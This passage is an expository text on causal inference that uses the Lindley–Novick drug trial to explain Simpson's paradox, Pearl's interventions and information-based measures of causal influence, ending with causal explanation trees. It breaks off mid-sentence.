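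1. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the average of the rates for treated men and treated women, with weights P(man | do(drug)) and P(woman | do(drug)). Without the drug, we average the untreated rates with weights P(man | do(no drug)) and P(woman | do(no drug)).
2. Giving or withholding a drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so both averages use the same weights, P(man) and P(woman).
3. The drug lowers the rate for men and the rate for women. With equal weights, the first average must be lower than the second.

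The second step of the argument fails for the observed rates, because men make up 75% of the patients who took the drug and 25% of those who didn't. Lindley and Novick wanted to say that the treatment has no effect on sex, but they had only conditional probabilities to express this. They wrote that the probability of being a man given the treatment equals the probability of being a man, but in the table these are 0.75 and 0.5. Pearl's notation expresses the intended claim as P(man | do(drug)) = P(man), which is true.

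The statistician L. J. Savage proposed the original sure-thing principle in 1954 as a rule for preferences. If you would prefer one option knowing that an event happened, and also knowing that it didn't, you should prefer it when you don't know whether it happened. Colin Blyth objected in 1972 that Simpson's paradox provides counterexamples. Chambaz, Drouet and Memetea (2020), in *Simpson's paradox, a tale of causality*, explore the objection with two bags of 40 marbles, using the same counts as the drug trial. The bags correspond to men and women, large and small marbles to drug and no drug, and blue and red to recovery and no recovery.

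If we pour both bags into one box and draw a marble, a large one is blue 50% of the time and a small one 40%. If we instead toss a coin to choose a bag and then draw a marble of the size we want, a large one is blue 40% of the time and a small one 50%. In the box, deciding to draw a large marble makes it 75% likely that the marble came from the first bag, so the decision changes the chance of each bag and the principle doesn't apply. With the coin toss, each bag stays 50% likely whichever size we choose, so the principle applies. Blyth's bets are on draws from the box, while prescribing a drug is like drawing after the coin toss.

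Randomization removes the reversal for the same reason. If a coin decides who gets the drug, the coin is the drug's only parent, so the arrow from sex is gone from the trial itself as well as from our calculation. On average, 20 men and 20 women take the drug, and 12 of the men and 4 of the women recover, or 40% overall. Of the 20 men and 20 women who don't take it, 14 men and 6 women recover, or 50%. The recovery rates we see with and without the drug now match the rates we would get by giving it to everyone or to no one. A coin also removes the arrows from causes that nobody has thought of, which adjustment can't do.

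Rescaling a trial's results so that each subgroup has as many treated as untreated patients prevents a reversal, but it doesn't show which way of dividing the patients is right. Malinas's *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* (2001) describes a fictitious trial in which the drug does worse than a placebo among both men and women. When the same patients are divided by age instead, the drug does better both among those under 50 (57% against 33%) and among those over 50 (53% against 50%). After rescaling by sex, the drug does worse than the placebo overall, but after rescaling by age, it does better.

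### The same numbers with blood pressure

Lindley and Novick had already shown that the same numbers can require a different answer when they describe a different situation. They replaced the patients with plants, with colour as the treatment, yield as the outcome and height as the third variable, and this time they used the combined table. Height differs from sex because the treatment affects it. Pearl's version keeps the patients and replaces sex with blood pressure measured after treatment.

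We can replace "man" with "healthy blood pressure" and "woman" with "high blood pressure", and keep every count in the table the same. In this version, the drug improves blood pressure, which is healthy in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones. The arrows are drug → blood pressure, blood pressure → recovery and drug → recovery. Blood pressure is a mediator, and the drug has no parents.

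There is therefore nothing to adjust for, and P(recovery | do(drug)) equals P(recovery | drug), which is 0.50. The probability of recovery without the drug is 0.40, so giving the drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

| | Third variable is sex | Third variable is blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Its link with the drug | sex → drug | drug → blood pressure |
| Recovery if everyone takes the drug | 40% | 50% |
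| Recovery if nobody does | 50% | 40% |
| Total effect of the drug | −10 points | +10 points |
| Direct effect of the drug | −10 points | −10 points |

The total effect of a cause is its effect along all paths, and the direct effect is the part that remains when we hold the mediators fixed. The mediator here is blood pressure, so we find the direct effect by comparing patients with the same blood pressure. The drug lowers recovery from 70% to 60% if blood pressure is healthy and from 30% to 20% if it is high, so the direct effect is −10 percentage points. Healthy blood pressure raises recovery by 40 points, and the drug makes it 50 points more common, which adds 0.5 × 40 = 20 points. The total effect is therefore −10 + 20 = +10 points. If the drug had raised the share of patients with healthy blood pressure by only 25 points, from 25% to 50%, the two effects would have cancelled, and 40%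 of patients would have recovered with or without it.

The 20 points that came from an uneven share of men in the first story are now a benefit of the drug. It follows that the evidential methods, whose scores do not depend on the graph, would have been right to credit the drug in this trial. (A causal explanation tree, by contrast, would come out differently on the two graphs.)

Which effect we want depends on the question. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe wants the total effect, because a patient who takes the drug gets both its harm and its benefit. A chemist might care more about the direct effect, since a drug that improved blood pressure without the harm would raise recovery by 20 points instead of 10. A similar choice arises with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where about 44% of men and 35% of women got in. Dong and colleagues treat the choice of department as a mediator,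 since men and women applied to different departments and some were harder to enter. To find out whether admissions committees discriminated, we need the direct effect of sex, so it is right to hold department fixed.

Holding a mediator fixed can bias the estimate of the direct effect. Pearl's *Lord's Paradox Revisited* notes that the total and direct effects can both be estimated from the data if there is no confounding, which for the direct effect includes confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Suppose that physical fitness improves both blood pressure and recovery. Blood pressure is then a collider on the path drug → blood pressure ← fitness → recovery, and conditioning on it opens the path. Among patients with healthy blood pressure, the untreated are more likely to be fit than the treated, whose blood pressure may be healthy because of the drug. The drug's direct effect would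 therefore look more harmful than it is. Randomizing the drug would not remove this bias, because fitness would still affect both blood pressure and recovery. The estimate of the total effect would still be correct, since it does not hold blood pressure fixed.

### The table cannot choose the graph

The table of 80 patients fits equally well whether the arrow runs from the drug to the third variable or from the third variable to the drug. More patients would not help decide between the two graphs, because both predict the same proportions at any sample size.

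We may not be able to tell from a third variable's name whether to hold it fixed. In Fong's example, patients given a treatment for a heart condition recover more often than untreated patients, both among those with healthy blood pressure afterwards (80% against 50%) and among the rest (15% against 10%), but slightly less often overall (39% against 42%). If the treatment changes blood pressure, the overall figures are the right ones, and Fong would not recommend it. If it doesn't, then whatever determines blood pressure must also have influenced who got the treatment, and we should adjust for blood pressure, which gives recovery rates of 51% with treatment and 34% without. Doctors measure blood pressure after treatment in both cases, so the timing of the measurement doesn't determine which figures to use.

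Timing alone does not determine which variables to hold fixed, because adjusting for a variable that comes before the treatment can introduce bias. Pearl gives a graph in which this happens. Suppose the third variable is whether the patient had a check-up in the year before the trial. Patients who trust medicine go for check-ups and also take the drug, and patients who are strong enough to travel go for check-ups and also recover. The check-up affects neither the drug nor recovery, but it is a collider between trust and strength, so adjusting for it opens a back-door path that is otherwise blocked. This graph can also produce the counts in our table, and under it the drug raises recovery by 10 points.

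One can test by simulation whether a graph leads to the right advice. Pearl proposes a game in which a challenger invents a causal story and chooses numbers that produce a reversal. The analyst hears the story but not the numbers, and says which table to trust. The challenger then simulates a randomized trial on the same invented population to check the answer. Pearl says the analyst will be right whatever the numbers are. The game tests the reasoning from graph to answer, but not whether the graph drawn for a real trial is correct.

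### How much the counts say without a graph

Even without assuming a causal graph, we can put bounds on P(recovery | do(drug)). Forty patients took the drug, and 20 of them recovered. We don't know how many of the other 40 would have recovered if they had taken it, and the number could be anywhere from none to all. So if everyone had taken the drug, between 20 and 60 of the 80 patients would have recovered, and P(recovery | do(drug)) lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

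Of the 40 untreated patients, 16 recovered. We don't know how the treated patients would have done without the drug, so if nobody had taken it, between 16 and 56 of the 80 patients would have recovered. This puts P(recovery | do(no drug)) between 0.20 and 0.70, and the drug's effect could therefore be anything from −0.45 to +0.55. When treatment and outcome each have two values, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so counts like these can never show by themselves whether a treatment helps.

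Recording the patients' sex does not by itself narrow the range. On the drug, between 18 and 28 of the men and between 2 and 32 of the women would recover, which again adds up to between 20 and 60 patients. Sex narrows the range only if we assume that treated and untreated patients of the same sex are otherwise alike, and then the range shrinks to a single recovery rate of 0.40.

In this example, if treatment and outcome have unmeasured common causes, the probability of success under the intervention could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The data rule out values outside this range because we already know how the patients who took the drug fared with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy slightly overstates the uncertainty when it says that the data are compatible with any probability.

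### Objections

Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, thinks Pearl was too quick to rule out conditioning on a variable like blood pressure. Causal or not, such a variable can carry important information about the treatment and outcome, the design of the study or things nobody observed. Armistead recommends examining any reversal closely before accepting either table, since sometimes neither is trustworthy and sometimes both are informative.

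Much of this is compatible with Pearl's account. The divided table for blood pressure is informative because it gives the direct effect. Pearl also agrees that both tables are wrong for some graphs, because a hidden common cause remains after adjusting for the third variable, and he recommends the combined table for blood pressure only if the drug and recovery have no common cause. Chambaz and colleagues make a similar point about a real comparison of two kidney stone treatments. They adjust for stone size, but this would not be enough if age affected stone size, treatment and outcome. Still, none of this gives a doctor a reason to use the divided table when the graph for blood pressure is correct. Armistead's advice is most useful before the graph is settled, when an imbalance as large as 75% against 25% should make people ask how patients came to be treated.

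Aris Spanos, an econometrician, objects that discussions like this one treat observed frequencies as if they were probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that many of the best-known empirical cases of such reversals come from misspecified statistical models, whose assumptions the data violate. In his example, a regression relating income and education gives a negative slope for everyone together but positive slopes for men and women separately. He concludes that the model for everyone is invalid because men and women have different averages. The encyclopedia's reply is that if different averages were enough to invalidate a model, there could be no real populations in which effects differ between groups.

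That reply seems right about the rule, but Spanos's worry about data is reasonable. The drug trial avoids this problem only because Lindley and Novick ask us to imagine the counts multiplied by 10,000. In a real trial with 80 patients, the adjusted effect of −10 points would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 11 points. The 20% recovery rate for treated women is based on only ten people. Even if we used a correct graph to choose which effect to estimate, we would still know very little about its size.

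Dong and colleagues accept that Pearl's analysis covers many important cases but describe three kinds of reversal that it misses. They use "confounding" broadly, to include holding the wrong variable fixed as well as overlooking a common cause.

The first kind arises by chance. In one of their examples, selfish individuals have more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two groups (4 against 3, and 2 against 1), but fewer overall (2.4 against 2.6), because most of the selfish ones happen to live in the less fertile group. If this is an accident of how two small groups split off from a larger population, no arrow connects selfishness with the group. The back-door criterion then allows us to use either the combined figures or the figures for each group, even though they disagree. It can't detect the accident because it concerns probabilities, which the accident doesn't affect. The equivalent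 in the drug trial would be a random assignment that happened to put 30 of the 40 men on the drug. If 40 of the 80 patients got the drug at random, the chance of 30 or more of them being men would be less than one in 100,000. But smaller imbalances are common, and adjusting for sex is sensible even in a randomized trial.

The second kind comes from adding together quantities that have different effects. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects on heart disease. In Dong and colleagues' invented data, total cholesterol is unrelated to heart disease overall, but higher totals go with more disease both among people with low levels of the "good" type and among people with high levels of it. They resolve this by studying the two types separately. The equivalent in the trial would be a "drug" that was two different pills, so do(drug) would not specify which pill to give.

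In the third kind, the cases influence one another. If we measure American children's height and Chinese children's knowledge of mathematics every year, the two are unrelated within any year but strongly related over six years, as all the children get older. Dong and colleagues attribute this to each child's height and knowledge depending on their values the year before, not to time as a common cause, and they would treat each year's measurement as a separate variable. If the 80 patients had an infectious disease, treating one could change another's chance of recovery. The 40% and the bounds of 0.25 and 0.75 could then be wrong, since both assume that each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment.

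Dong and colleagues also warn that odds ratios, which medical researchers often use to report effects, need not average across groups. The odds of recovery are the number of patients who recover divided by the number who don't. In the randomized version of the trial, the drug multiplies the odds by 0.64 for men and 0.58 for women, but by 0.67 for everyone together, a weaker effect than for either sex. This happens even though nothing confounds the trial. The overall difference in recovery rates, however, is always an average of the differences in the groups, and here the drug lowers the recovery rate by the same 10 points for men, for women and overall.

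## Measuring causal influence when some paths are blocked

Giving patients the drug lowers recovery by ten percentage points. This difference is easy to interpret because there are only two treatments to compare. Many explanations involve causes with more than two values, such as blood group or dose, and no single difference describes their effects. Information, measured in bits, can be calculated for variables with any number of values.

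The mutual information that Flores and colleagues use to build their trees is one such amount. It is zero if the two variables are independent, and it is the same whichever of them we learn:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | a) log₂ [p(b | a) / p(b)]

In the trial, 45% of patients recover, so whether a given patient recovers is almost as uncertain as a fair coin toss, at 0.993 bits. Learning the patient's sex reduces this uncertainty by 0.091 bits on average, and learning whether the patient took the drug reduces it by 0.007 bits.

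These figures measure evidence, which a common cause alone can produce. In the earlier example, where the drug has no effect but men take it more often, treatment and recovery share 0.029 bits of information, four times as much as in the trial.

### From observing to setting

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani (2006) wanted a version of mutual information that would measure how much one variable affects another. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, they compare the problem to tracking the water in a river by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looking for it downstream. In a causal graph, the equivalent is to set a variable at random, so that nothing upstream can have influenced its value, and measure how much information other variables then carry about that value.

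Their causal information flow from A to B is

I(A → B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | do(a)) log₂ [p(b | do(a)) / p*(b)]

The first sum runs over the values of A and the second over the values of B. The weight p(a) is how often A takes the value a when nobody intervenes. The term p(b | do(a)) is computed from the causal graph by truncated factorization, and p*(b) is its average over the values of A, weighted by p(a). If B has the same distribution under every setting of A, each logarithm is zero and so is the flow. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that removing the interventions from the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

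Recovery has probability 0.40 if everyone takes the drug and 0.50 if nobody does. Both settings have weight 0.5, so the average is 0.45.

- Everyone takes the drug: 0.4 × log₂(0.40/0.45) + 0.6 × log₂(0.60/0.55) = 0.0073
- Nobody does: 0.5 × log₂(0.50/0.45) + 0.5 × log₂(0.50/0.55) = 0.0072

The flow from the drug to recovery is the average of these, about 0.007 bits. Sex has no parents in the graph, so setting it gives the same probabilities as observing it, 62.5% recovery for men and 27.5% for women. The flow from sex to recovery is therefore 0.091 bits, the same as the mutual information. This is more than 12 times the drug's flow, although the gap in recovery is only three and a half times as large, because for small effects the number of bits grows roughly with the square of the difference.

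The drug's flow also equals its mutual information with recovery, but only because of the numbers in this table. Intervening swaps the observed recovery rates of 50% and 40%, and the swap doesn't change the result because both treatments have the same weight.

That accident shows a limitation of the flow, which has no sign. A drug that raised recovery from 40% to 50% would have the same flow as one that lowered it from 50% to 40%. When the third variable is blood pressure instead of sex, for example, the drug helps, but its flow is still 0.007 bits. Anyone who uses the flow to choose explanatory variables has to check separately which setting makes recovery more likely.

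The two measures differ elsewhere. The flow from the useless drug to recovery is zero, although their mutual information is 0.029 bits. Sex and the drug have a mutual information of 0.189 bits. The flow from sex to the drug is also 0.189 bits, but the flow from the drug to sex is zero.

### Blocking by intervention

The flow from sex to recovery runs along two paths, the direct arrow and the path through the drug. To measure the direct arrow alone, we can set the drug as well, which Ay and Polani call imposing it. For a set of imposed variables S, the flow becomes

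I(A → B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a | do(s)) Σ p(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [p(b | do(a), do(s)) / p*(b | s)]

This is the earlier formula, computed for each value s that we might impose and then averaged according to how often each s occurs naturally. We now weight each setting of A by its probability after we set S, and p*(b | s) is the average over those settings.

If we impose the drug on everyone, 60% of men and 20% of women recover, and the flow from sex is 0.125 bits. If we impose no drug, the rates are 70% and 30%, and the flow is 0.119 bits. Blocking the path through the drug therefore raises the flow from sex from 0.091 bits to an average of 0.122. The flow rises because men are more likely to take the harmful drug, which offsets part of their advantage unless we impose the same treatment on both sexes.

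We can stop all flow from A to B by blocking only the directed paths, on which every arrow points away from A and towards B. Ay and Polani say that S ud-separates ("ud" is for unidirectional) B from A if every directed path from A to B goes through S. They prove (Theorem 2) that S ud-separates B from A if and only if, for every choice of probabilities that fits the graph, setting A makes no difference to B once we have set S.

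To prove this, first suppose that every directed path from A to B goes through S. Let C be the set of variables that A can reach without passing through S. B isn't in C. No variable outside C has a parent in C, except possibly S, and the intervention has removed the influence of S's parents. The probabilities of the variables in C therefore form a separate factor that sums to 1, and A disappears from the formula for B. Now suppose that some directed path from A to B avoids S. We can let each variable on that path copy the one before it and make every other variable a coin toss. B then always equals the value we gave A.

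So if the flow from A to B is positive with S imposed, some directed path from A to B avoids S. But the flow can be zero even when a path is open, because influences along different paths can cancel. In the blood pressure example where the drug's harm and benefit cancelled and 40% of patients recovered with or without the drug, the flow from the drug to recovery is zero with both paths open. Imposing blood pressure leaves only the harmful path, and the flow rises to 0.009 bits.

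Blocking by conditioning, which we test with d-separation, is more delicate because observing a variable also gives us evidence about its causes. Ay and Polani illustrate the difference with five variables and the arrows 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 3, 4 → 2 and 3 → 5. If we set variable 3, variable 1 can't influence either 4 or 5. If we observe variable 3 instead, variables 1 and 4 become dependent, because 3 is an effect of 2, a collider where the arrows from 1 and 4 meet. Any set that blocks by conditioning also blocks by intervention, but the reverse is not true.

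*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) adds that measuring the direct flow from A to B requires imposing either all the other sources of influence on B or at least enough of them to block every indirect directed path. *Direct and Indirect Effects* interprets the plain flow as a measure of the total effect and the flow with other variables imposed as a measure of the direct effect. It also notes that we sometimes want each patient's mediator to stay at the value it would have had without the treatment, and that imposing one value on everybody can't reproduce this.

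### The diamond network

Ay and Polani construct a small network that shows most clearly how much the choice of method matters. W is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. X and Y each copy W. Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Since X and Y are always equal, Z is always 0.

| | Mutual information | Causal information flow |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 bit | 0 bits from X to Y |
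| X and Y, holding W fixed | 0 bits | 0 bits from X to Y |
| W and Z, holding Y fixed | 0 bits | 1 bit from W to Z |

X and Y share one bit of information because both copy the same coin flip. No directed path leads from X to Y, so none of that information flows from X to Y.

In the last row, suppose we observe that Y is 0. Then W, X and Z are also 0, and knowing W adds no information about Z. If we instead set Y to 0, W is still a coin toss and X still copies it, but Z now equals X, because the exclusive-or of any value with 0 is the value itself. If we set Y to 1, Z is always the opposite of X. In both cases W completely determines Z, so the information flow from W to Z is one bit.

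If we don't impose anything, the flow from W to Z is also zero, because setting W changes X and Y together and Z stays at 0. Imposing Y therefore raises the flow from zero to its maximum. Imposing a variable can also have the opposite effect. If the drug worked only by improving blood pressure, imposing blood pressure would reduce the drug's flow to zero. Ay and Polani note that water behaves differently, since nobody expects to increase its flow by putting something in its way. Anyone who reports a flow should therefore also report which variables they imposed.

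### Same data, different flows

Ay and Polani then change only how Z works, in two ways. In the first system, Z copies X and ignores Y. In the second, Z copies X when X and Y agree, and is decided by a coin toss when they differ. Because X and Y never differ, the two systems would produce the same records however long we watched them. In both, X and Z share no information once we have observed Y.

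The two systems differ when we impose Y. In the first, Z still follows X, and the flow from X to Z is 1 bit. In the second, when we set Y to 0, Z is certainly 0 if X is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 if X is 1. If we set X to 0 or 1 equally often, Z is 0 three-quarters of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Knowing how we set X reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, because no uncertainty remains when X is 0 and 1 bit remains when X is 1. The flow is the difference, 0.31 bits.

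Even the graph and unlimited data don't determine the flow here, because the flow depends on what Z does in a situation that never arises. The drug trial would have the same problem if every man had taken the drug and no woman had. The records would then include no untreated men or treated women, so many different flows would fit them. In the actual table all four combinations of sex and treatment occur, so once we accept the graph, the counts determine the flows.

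Another pair of systems each has two machines that show 0 or 1 and update at every step. In the first system, each machine copies the other's last state, while in the second, each reverses its own. If the machines start in opposite states, both systems produce the same sequence. The flow from one machine to the other is 1 bit in the first system and zero in the second. Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between time series, is zero for both.

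In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) consider the example somewhat unfair because observation alone could not distinguish the two arrangements. They therefore add occasional copying errors, which make it possible to tell from the records which machine is copying which. As the errors become rarer, transfer entropy still falls to zero, while the influence of one machine on the other approaches one bit.

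### Cutting arrows instead of setting variables

Janzing and colleagues nevertheless reject Ay and Polani's flow as a measure of how strong an arrow is. They propose five postulates for such a measure:

- If an arrow or a set of arrows has zero strength, the observed probabilities must also fit the graph without it.
- If the graph consists only of X → Y, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between X and Y.
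- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint probabilities of those parents.
- The strength of X → Y is at least as large as the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other parents.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does each arrow in it.

Their counterexample uses exclusive-or again. Z is a fair coin toss, X is an unreliable copy of Z that is wrong almost half the time, and Y is 1 if X and Z differ. If we set X to either value, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 because Z is a fair coin, so the flow from X to Y is zero. But someone who knows Z can work out Y exactly from X, and can do little better than guess without X. Deleting the arrow from X to Y would leave a graph that contradicts the data, so a flow of zero violates the first postulate.

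A defender of the flow could reply that we should impose Z, which brings back almost the whole bit. Janzing and colleagues object to this version too, because it violates the third postulate, as the drug trial shows. The flow from the drug to recovery is 0.0065 bits if the third variable is sex and we impose it, but 0.0088 bits if the third variable is blood pressure and we impose that. The counts and the way recovery responds to its two parents are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the weights. When we set a patient's sex to "man", the chance that he takes the drug is 75%, but when we set a patient's blood pressure to "healthy", the chance remains 50%, because blood pressure doesn't influence who takes the drug.

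In their alternative, we cut the arrow and leave the variables alone. Recovery still needs some value for the treatment, so they replace the real one with a value drawn at random according to how common each value is overall. Their illustration is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the keenest to have it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to collecting the vaccines and handing out the same number at random. The strength of the arrow is the average distance, in bits, between the outcome's real probabilities and its probabilities after the cut:

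C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / Σ p(y | x′, z) p(x′)]

Here z stands for the values of Y's other parents, and the sum inside the brackets runs over every value x′ that X can take.

In the drug trial, we would hand out the 40 courses of treatment by lot. Men would then recover 65% of the time and women 25%, whatever treatment they had wanted. The actual recovery rates were 60% with the drug and 70% without it for men, and 20% and 30% for women. Comparing the two sets of rates gives the arrow from the drug to recovery a strength of 0.0087 bits. The arrow from sex to recovery has a strength of 0.120 bits.

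| Bits shared with recovery, or influence on it | Sex | Drug (with sex) | Blood pressure | Drug (with blood pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.091 | 0.0073 | 0.091 | 0.0073 |
| Mutual information given the other variable | 0.090 | 0.0065 | 0.090 | 0.0065 |
| Flow | 0.091 | 0.0073 | 0.120 | 0.0073 |
| Flow with the other variable imposed | 0.122 | 0.0065 | 0.090 | 0.0088 |
| Strength of the arrow | 0.120 | 0.0087 | 0.120 | 0.0087 |

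Only the two flows change with the graph. Whether that is a fault depends on what we want to measure. Someone who wants the strength of one arrow can reasonably insist that the source of the correlation between the causes shouldn't matter. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs the total effect, which does depend on the rest of the graph. Janzing and colleagues likewise say that the right measure may depend on its purpose, and they don't claim that a measure violating their postulates is inappropriate.

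Measuring arrows one at a time also has a drawback, because it can miss their combined influence. They illustrate this with an error-correcting code in which a receiver gets three copies of a one-bit signal and goes with the majority. Cutting any one of the three arrows changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but cutting all three destroys the whole bit. Anyone who assigned credit by the strength of single arrows would therefore give none to any of the copies.

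### Ay's revision

Ay (2021) later questioned the flow too, in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, because it measures a system under intervention, which leaves it unclear how much information flows when nobody intervenes. He also notes that the flows from several causes need not add up to the total. Together, sex and the drug share 0.098 bits with recovery. If we start with the flow from sex and add the flow from the drug with sex imposed, we get 0.091 + 0.0065, which matches that total. If we start with the flow from the drug and add the flow from sex with the drug imposed, we get 0.007 + 0.122, or 0.129, which exceeds it.

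Ay's replacement uses conditional probabilities without any intervention, but first merges any values of a cause that give the outcome the same probabilities whatever values the other causes take. Suppose that Z copies Y, and that X always happens to equal Y. With ordinary mutual information, we can credit X with the whole bit and Y with nothing. In Ay's version, the values of X merge because Z doesn't depend on X, so Y gets the whole bit. The amounts credited to X and Y add up to the full mutual information whichever cause we count first, and Ay shows that the new measure has the properties that Janzing and colleagues asked for.

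The revised measure is so far limited to networks with several inputs and a single output, and its value can change abruptly. In Ay's example, the outcome almost always copies one cause and very rarely copies a second. The second cause gets zero credit if the outcome never copies it, but it gets credit for its full mutual information with the outcome if there is any chance of copying.

This removes the confounding when the drug is useless, because "drug" and "no drug" merge and the drug correctly gets zero instead of 0.029 bits. But if the drug changed anyone's chance of recovery by even a thousandth of a percentage point, the two values would stay separate and the drug would get nearly all of the 0.029 bits, which are due to the men who take it. In the actual trial, the drug does have an effect, so Ay's measure for the drug equals its mutual information with recovery. The measure is good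 at identifying causes that have no effect, but it seems worse than the measure it replaces for explaining a recovery.

There may be no perfect measure of causal influence. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) presents an impossibility result for cases where different sets of variables each carry all the available information about an outcome. This happens in the diamond network when Z copies X or Y, since either alone predicts Z perfectly. If we add a little noise to X, then Y becomes the only variable we need and X should get no credit, but if we add the noise to Y instead, the credit should go to X.

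Researchers still use both approaches. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies Janzing and colleagues' measure to social survey data and finds that economic hardship and demographics strongly influence cultural conservatism, though the size of the influence varies substantially between countries. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a study of living systems, uses intervention to measure how reliably a change on one side of a boundary reaches the other, because mutual information between the two sides could be due to a common input.

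### Causal information gain

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a newer measure, causal information gain, as the uncertainty about an outcome before an intervention minus the average uncertainty after it. Calculating it requires specifying how often the intervention chooses each value. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove that, unlike mutual information or Ay and Polani's flow, causal information gain can be negative, because an intervention can make an outcome harder to predict.

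If a coin toss decides whether the patients in the trial get the drug, and we know how it landed, the gain is 0.007 bits, the same as the flow. We can also calculate the gain for each treatment separately. If everyone takes the drug, 40% recover, and the uncertainty about a patient's recovery falls from 0.993 bits to 0.971, a gain of 0.022. If nobody takes it, 50% recover, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, a gain of −0.007. Withholding the drug is the better treatment, but its gain is negative because recovery is harder to predict when its probability is 50% than when it is 40%.

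## Building a causal explanation tree

Nielsen and colleagues kept the tree format of Flores and colleagues but changed the criterion for selecting variables. Their causal explanation tree (CET) uses causal information flow, so a variable can enter an explanation only if it influences the explanandum. The algorithm takes a causal graph with its probabilities, the explanandum, any other observations, a list of explanatory variables and a stopping threshold α. The list can include variables already observed, so a patient's known sex can count as a reason for his recovery.

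### The algorithm

Ay and Polani's flow measures influence on a variable, averaged over the values it can take. The tree has to explain one value, so Nielsen and colleagues use only that value's part of the flow and divide it by the value's probability. For an explanatory variable X and an explanandum e,

I(X → e) = Σ [p(x) p(e | do(x)) / p(e)] × log₂ [p(e | do(x)) / p*(e)]

The sum runs over the values of X, and p*(e) is the average of p(e | do(x)) weighted by p(x). In the drug trial, the flow from sex to recovery is 0.112 bits, and to non-recovery 0.074 bits. The average of these, weighted by 45% and 55%, is the flow of 0.091 bits.

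The algorithm then builds the tree from the top.

1. Given the observations, compute the flow from each explanatory variable to the explanandum, and put the variable with the largest flow at the top.
2. Draw a branch for each value of that variable.
3. On each branch, treat the chosen value as an intervention, compute the flows from the remaining variables again, and add the variable with the largest.
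4. Stop a branch when the largest remaining flow is below α.
5. Label each branch with log₂ [p(e | o, do(path)) / p(e | o)], where o stands for the observations and the path is every setting from the top of the tree down to that branch.

With base-2 logarithms, a label of +1 means that setting the path doubles the probability of the explanandum, and −1 means that it halves that probability. Nielsen and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but base 2 gives labels in bits.

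They set α to zero in their experiments. The flow from an unobserved variable is never negative, so we have to read step 4 as also stopping when the flow is exactly zero. Otherwise, every branch would continue through irrelevant variables until no variables were left.

The algorithm requires less computation than Flores's older one. With 20 two-valued variables, it needs about 40 calculations on the network at each node, compared with 1,600 for Flores's, which compares every explanatory variable with every other.

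### The tree for the drug trial

The flow to recovery is 0.112 bits from sex and 0.009 bits from the drug, so sex goes at the top of the tree. The flow from the drug is then 0.003 bits when we set sex to "man" and 0.019 bits when we set it to "woman". Both are above zero, so the algorithm splits both branches on the drug.

| Path | Recovery rate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 62.5% | +0.47 |
| Man, no drug | 70% | +0.64 |
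| Man, took the drug | 60% | +0.42 |
| Woman | 27.5% | −0.71 |
| Woman, no drug | 30% | −0.58 |
| Woman, took the drug | 20% | −1.17 |

The tree's best explanation of the recovery is "man, no drug". The most probable explanation is "man, took the drug", because most men took it. The label depends only on how often men recover when someone sets their treatment, not on how many men took the drug.

Nielsen and colleagues consider these labels sensible because branches without the drug rank higher. That is true within each sex, but "man, took the drug" ranks above "woman, no drug" and has a positive label, so someone who read only that line could easily conclude that the drug had helped. The label compares a man on the drug with the average patient, so it combines the advantage of being a man with the harm of the drug. To see the harm, we have to compare the two branches for men, where the label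 falls from 0.64 without the drug to 0.42 with it.

The harm is easier to see if we already know the patient's sex. Suppose we include the observation that he is a man. The baseline in the label is then 62.5% instead of 45%. "No drug" gets +0.16 and "took the drug" gets −0.06.

The tree also depends on the threshold. Yuan and colleagues used 0.01 bits in their tests. At that threshold, the women's branch still splits, but the men's branch stops at "man", which becomes the best explanation, with a label of +0.47. At 0.02 bits, neither branch splits, so the drug doesn't appear in the tree.

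### Causes that act through other variables

Nielsen and colleagues used a network of lung diseases, usually called Asia, that shows what happens to causes further back in the causal chain. In it, a visit to Asia raises the chance of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the chances of lung cancer and bronchitis. An abnormal X-ray is 98% likely with tuberculosis or lung cancer and 5% likely with neither. All three diseases cause shortness of breath.

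When the explanandum is an abnormal X-ray, the flow is 1.09 bits from lung cancer, 0.18 from tuberculosis and 0.10 from smoking. Shortness of breath and bronchitis have zero flow because no directed path leads from either to the X-ray. Lung cancer has the largest flow, so it goes at the top. On the branch without lung cancer, the next variable is tuberculosis, whereas in Flores's tree it was shortness of breath. Lung cancer and tuberculosis both get a label of +3.15.

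Smoking never appears in the tree, although it raises the chance of an abnormal X-ray from 7% to 15%. All of its influence on the X-ray passes through lung cancer, so once the tree has set that variable, the flow from smoking is zero. The same happens to the visit to Asia once the tree has set tuberculosis. In a simple chain from cause to mediator to outcome, the flow from the cause is never larger than the flow from the mediator, so the cause never ranks above a mediator on the list.

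Nielsen and colleagues also asked why a smoker is short of breath. Flores's tree can't cite the smoking, because it treats everything observed as something to explain, and its best explanation is a normal X-ray. The causal tree can. When the algorithm considers an observed variable, it temporarily removes the observation and scores only the value the variable actually has:

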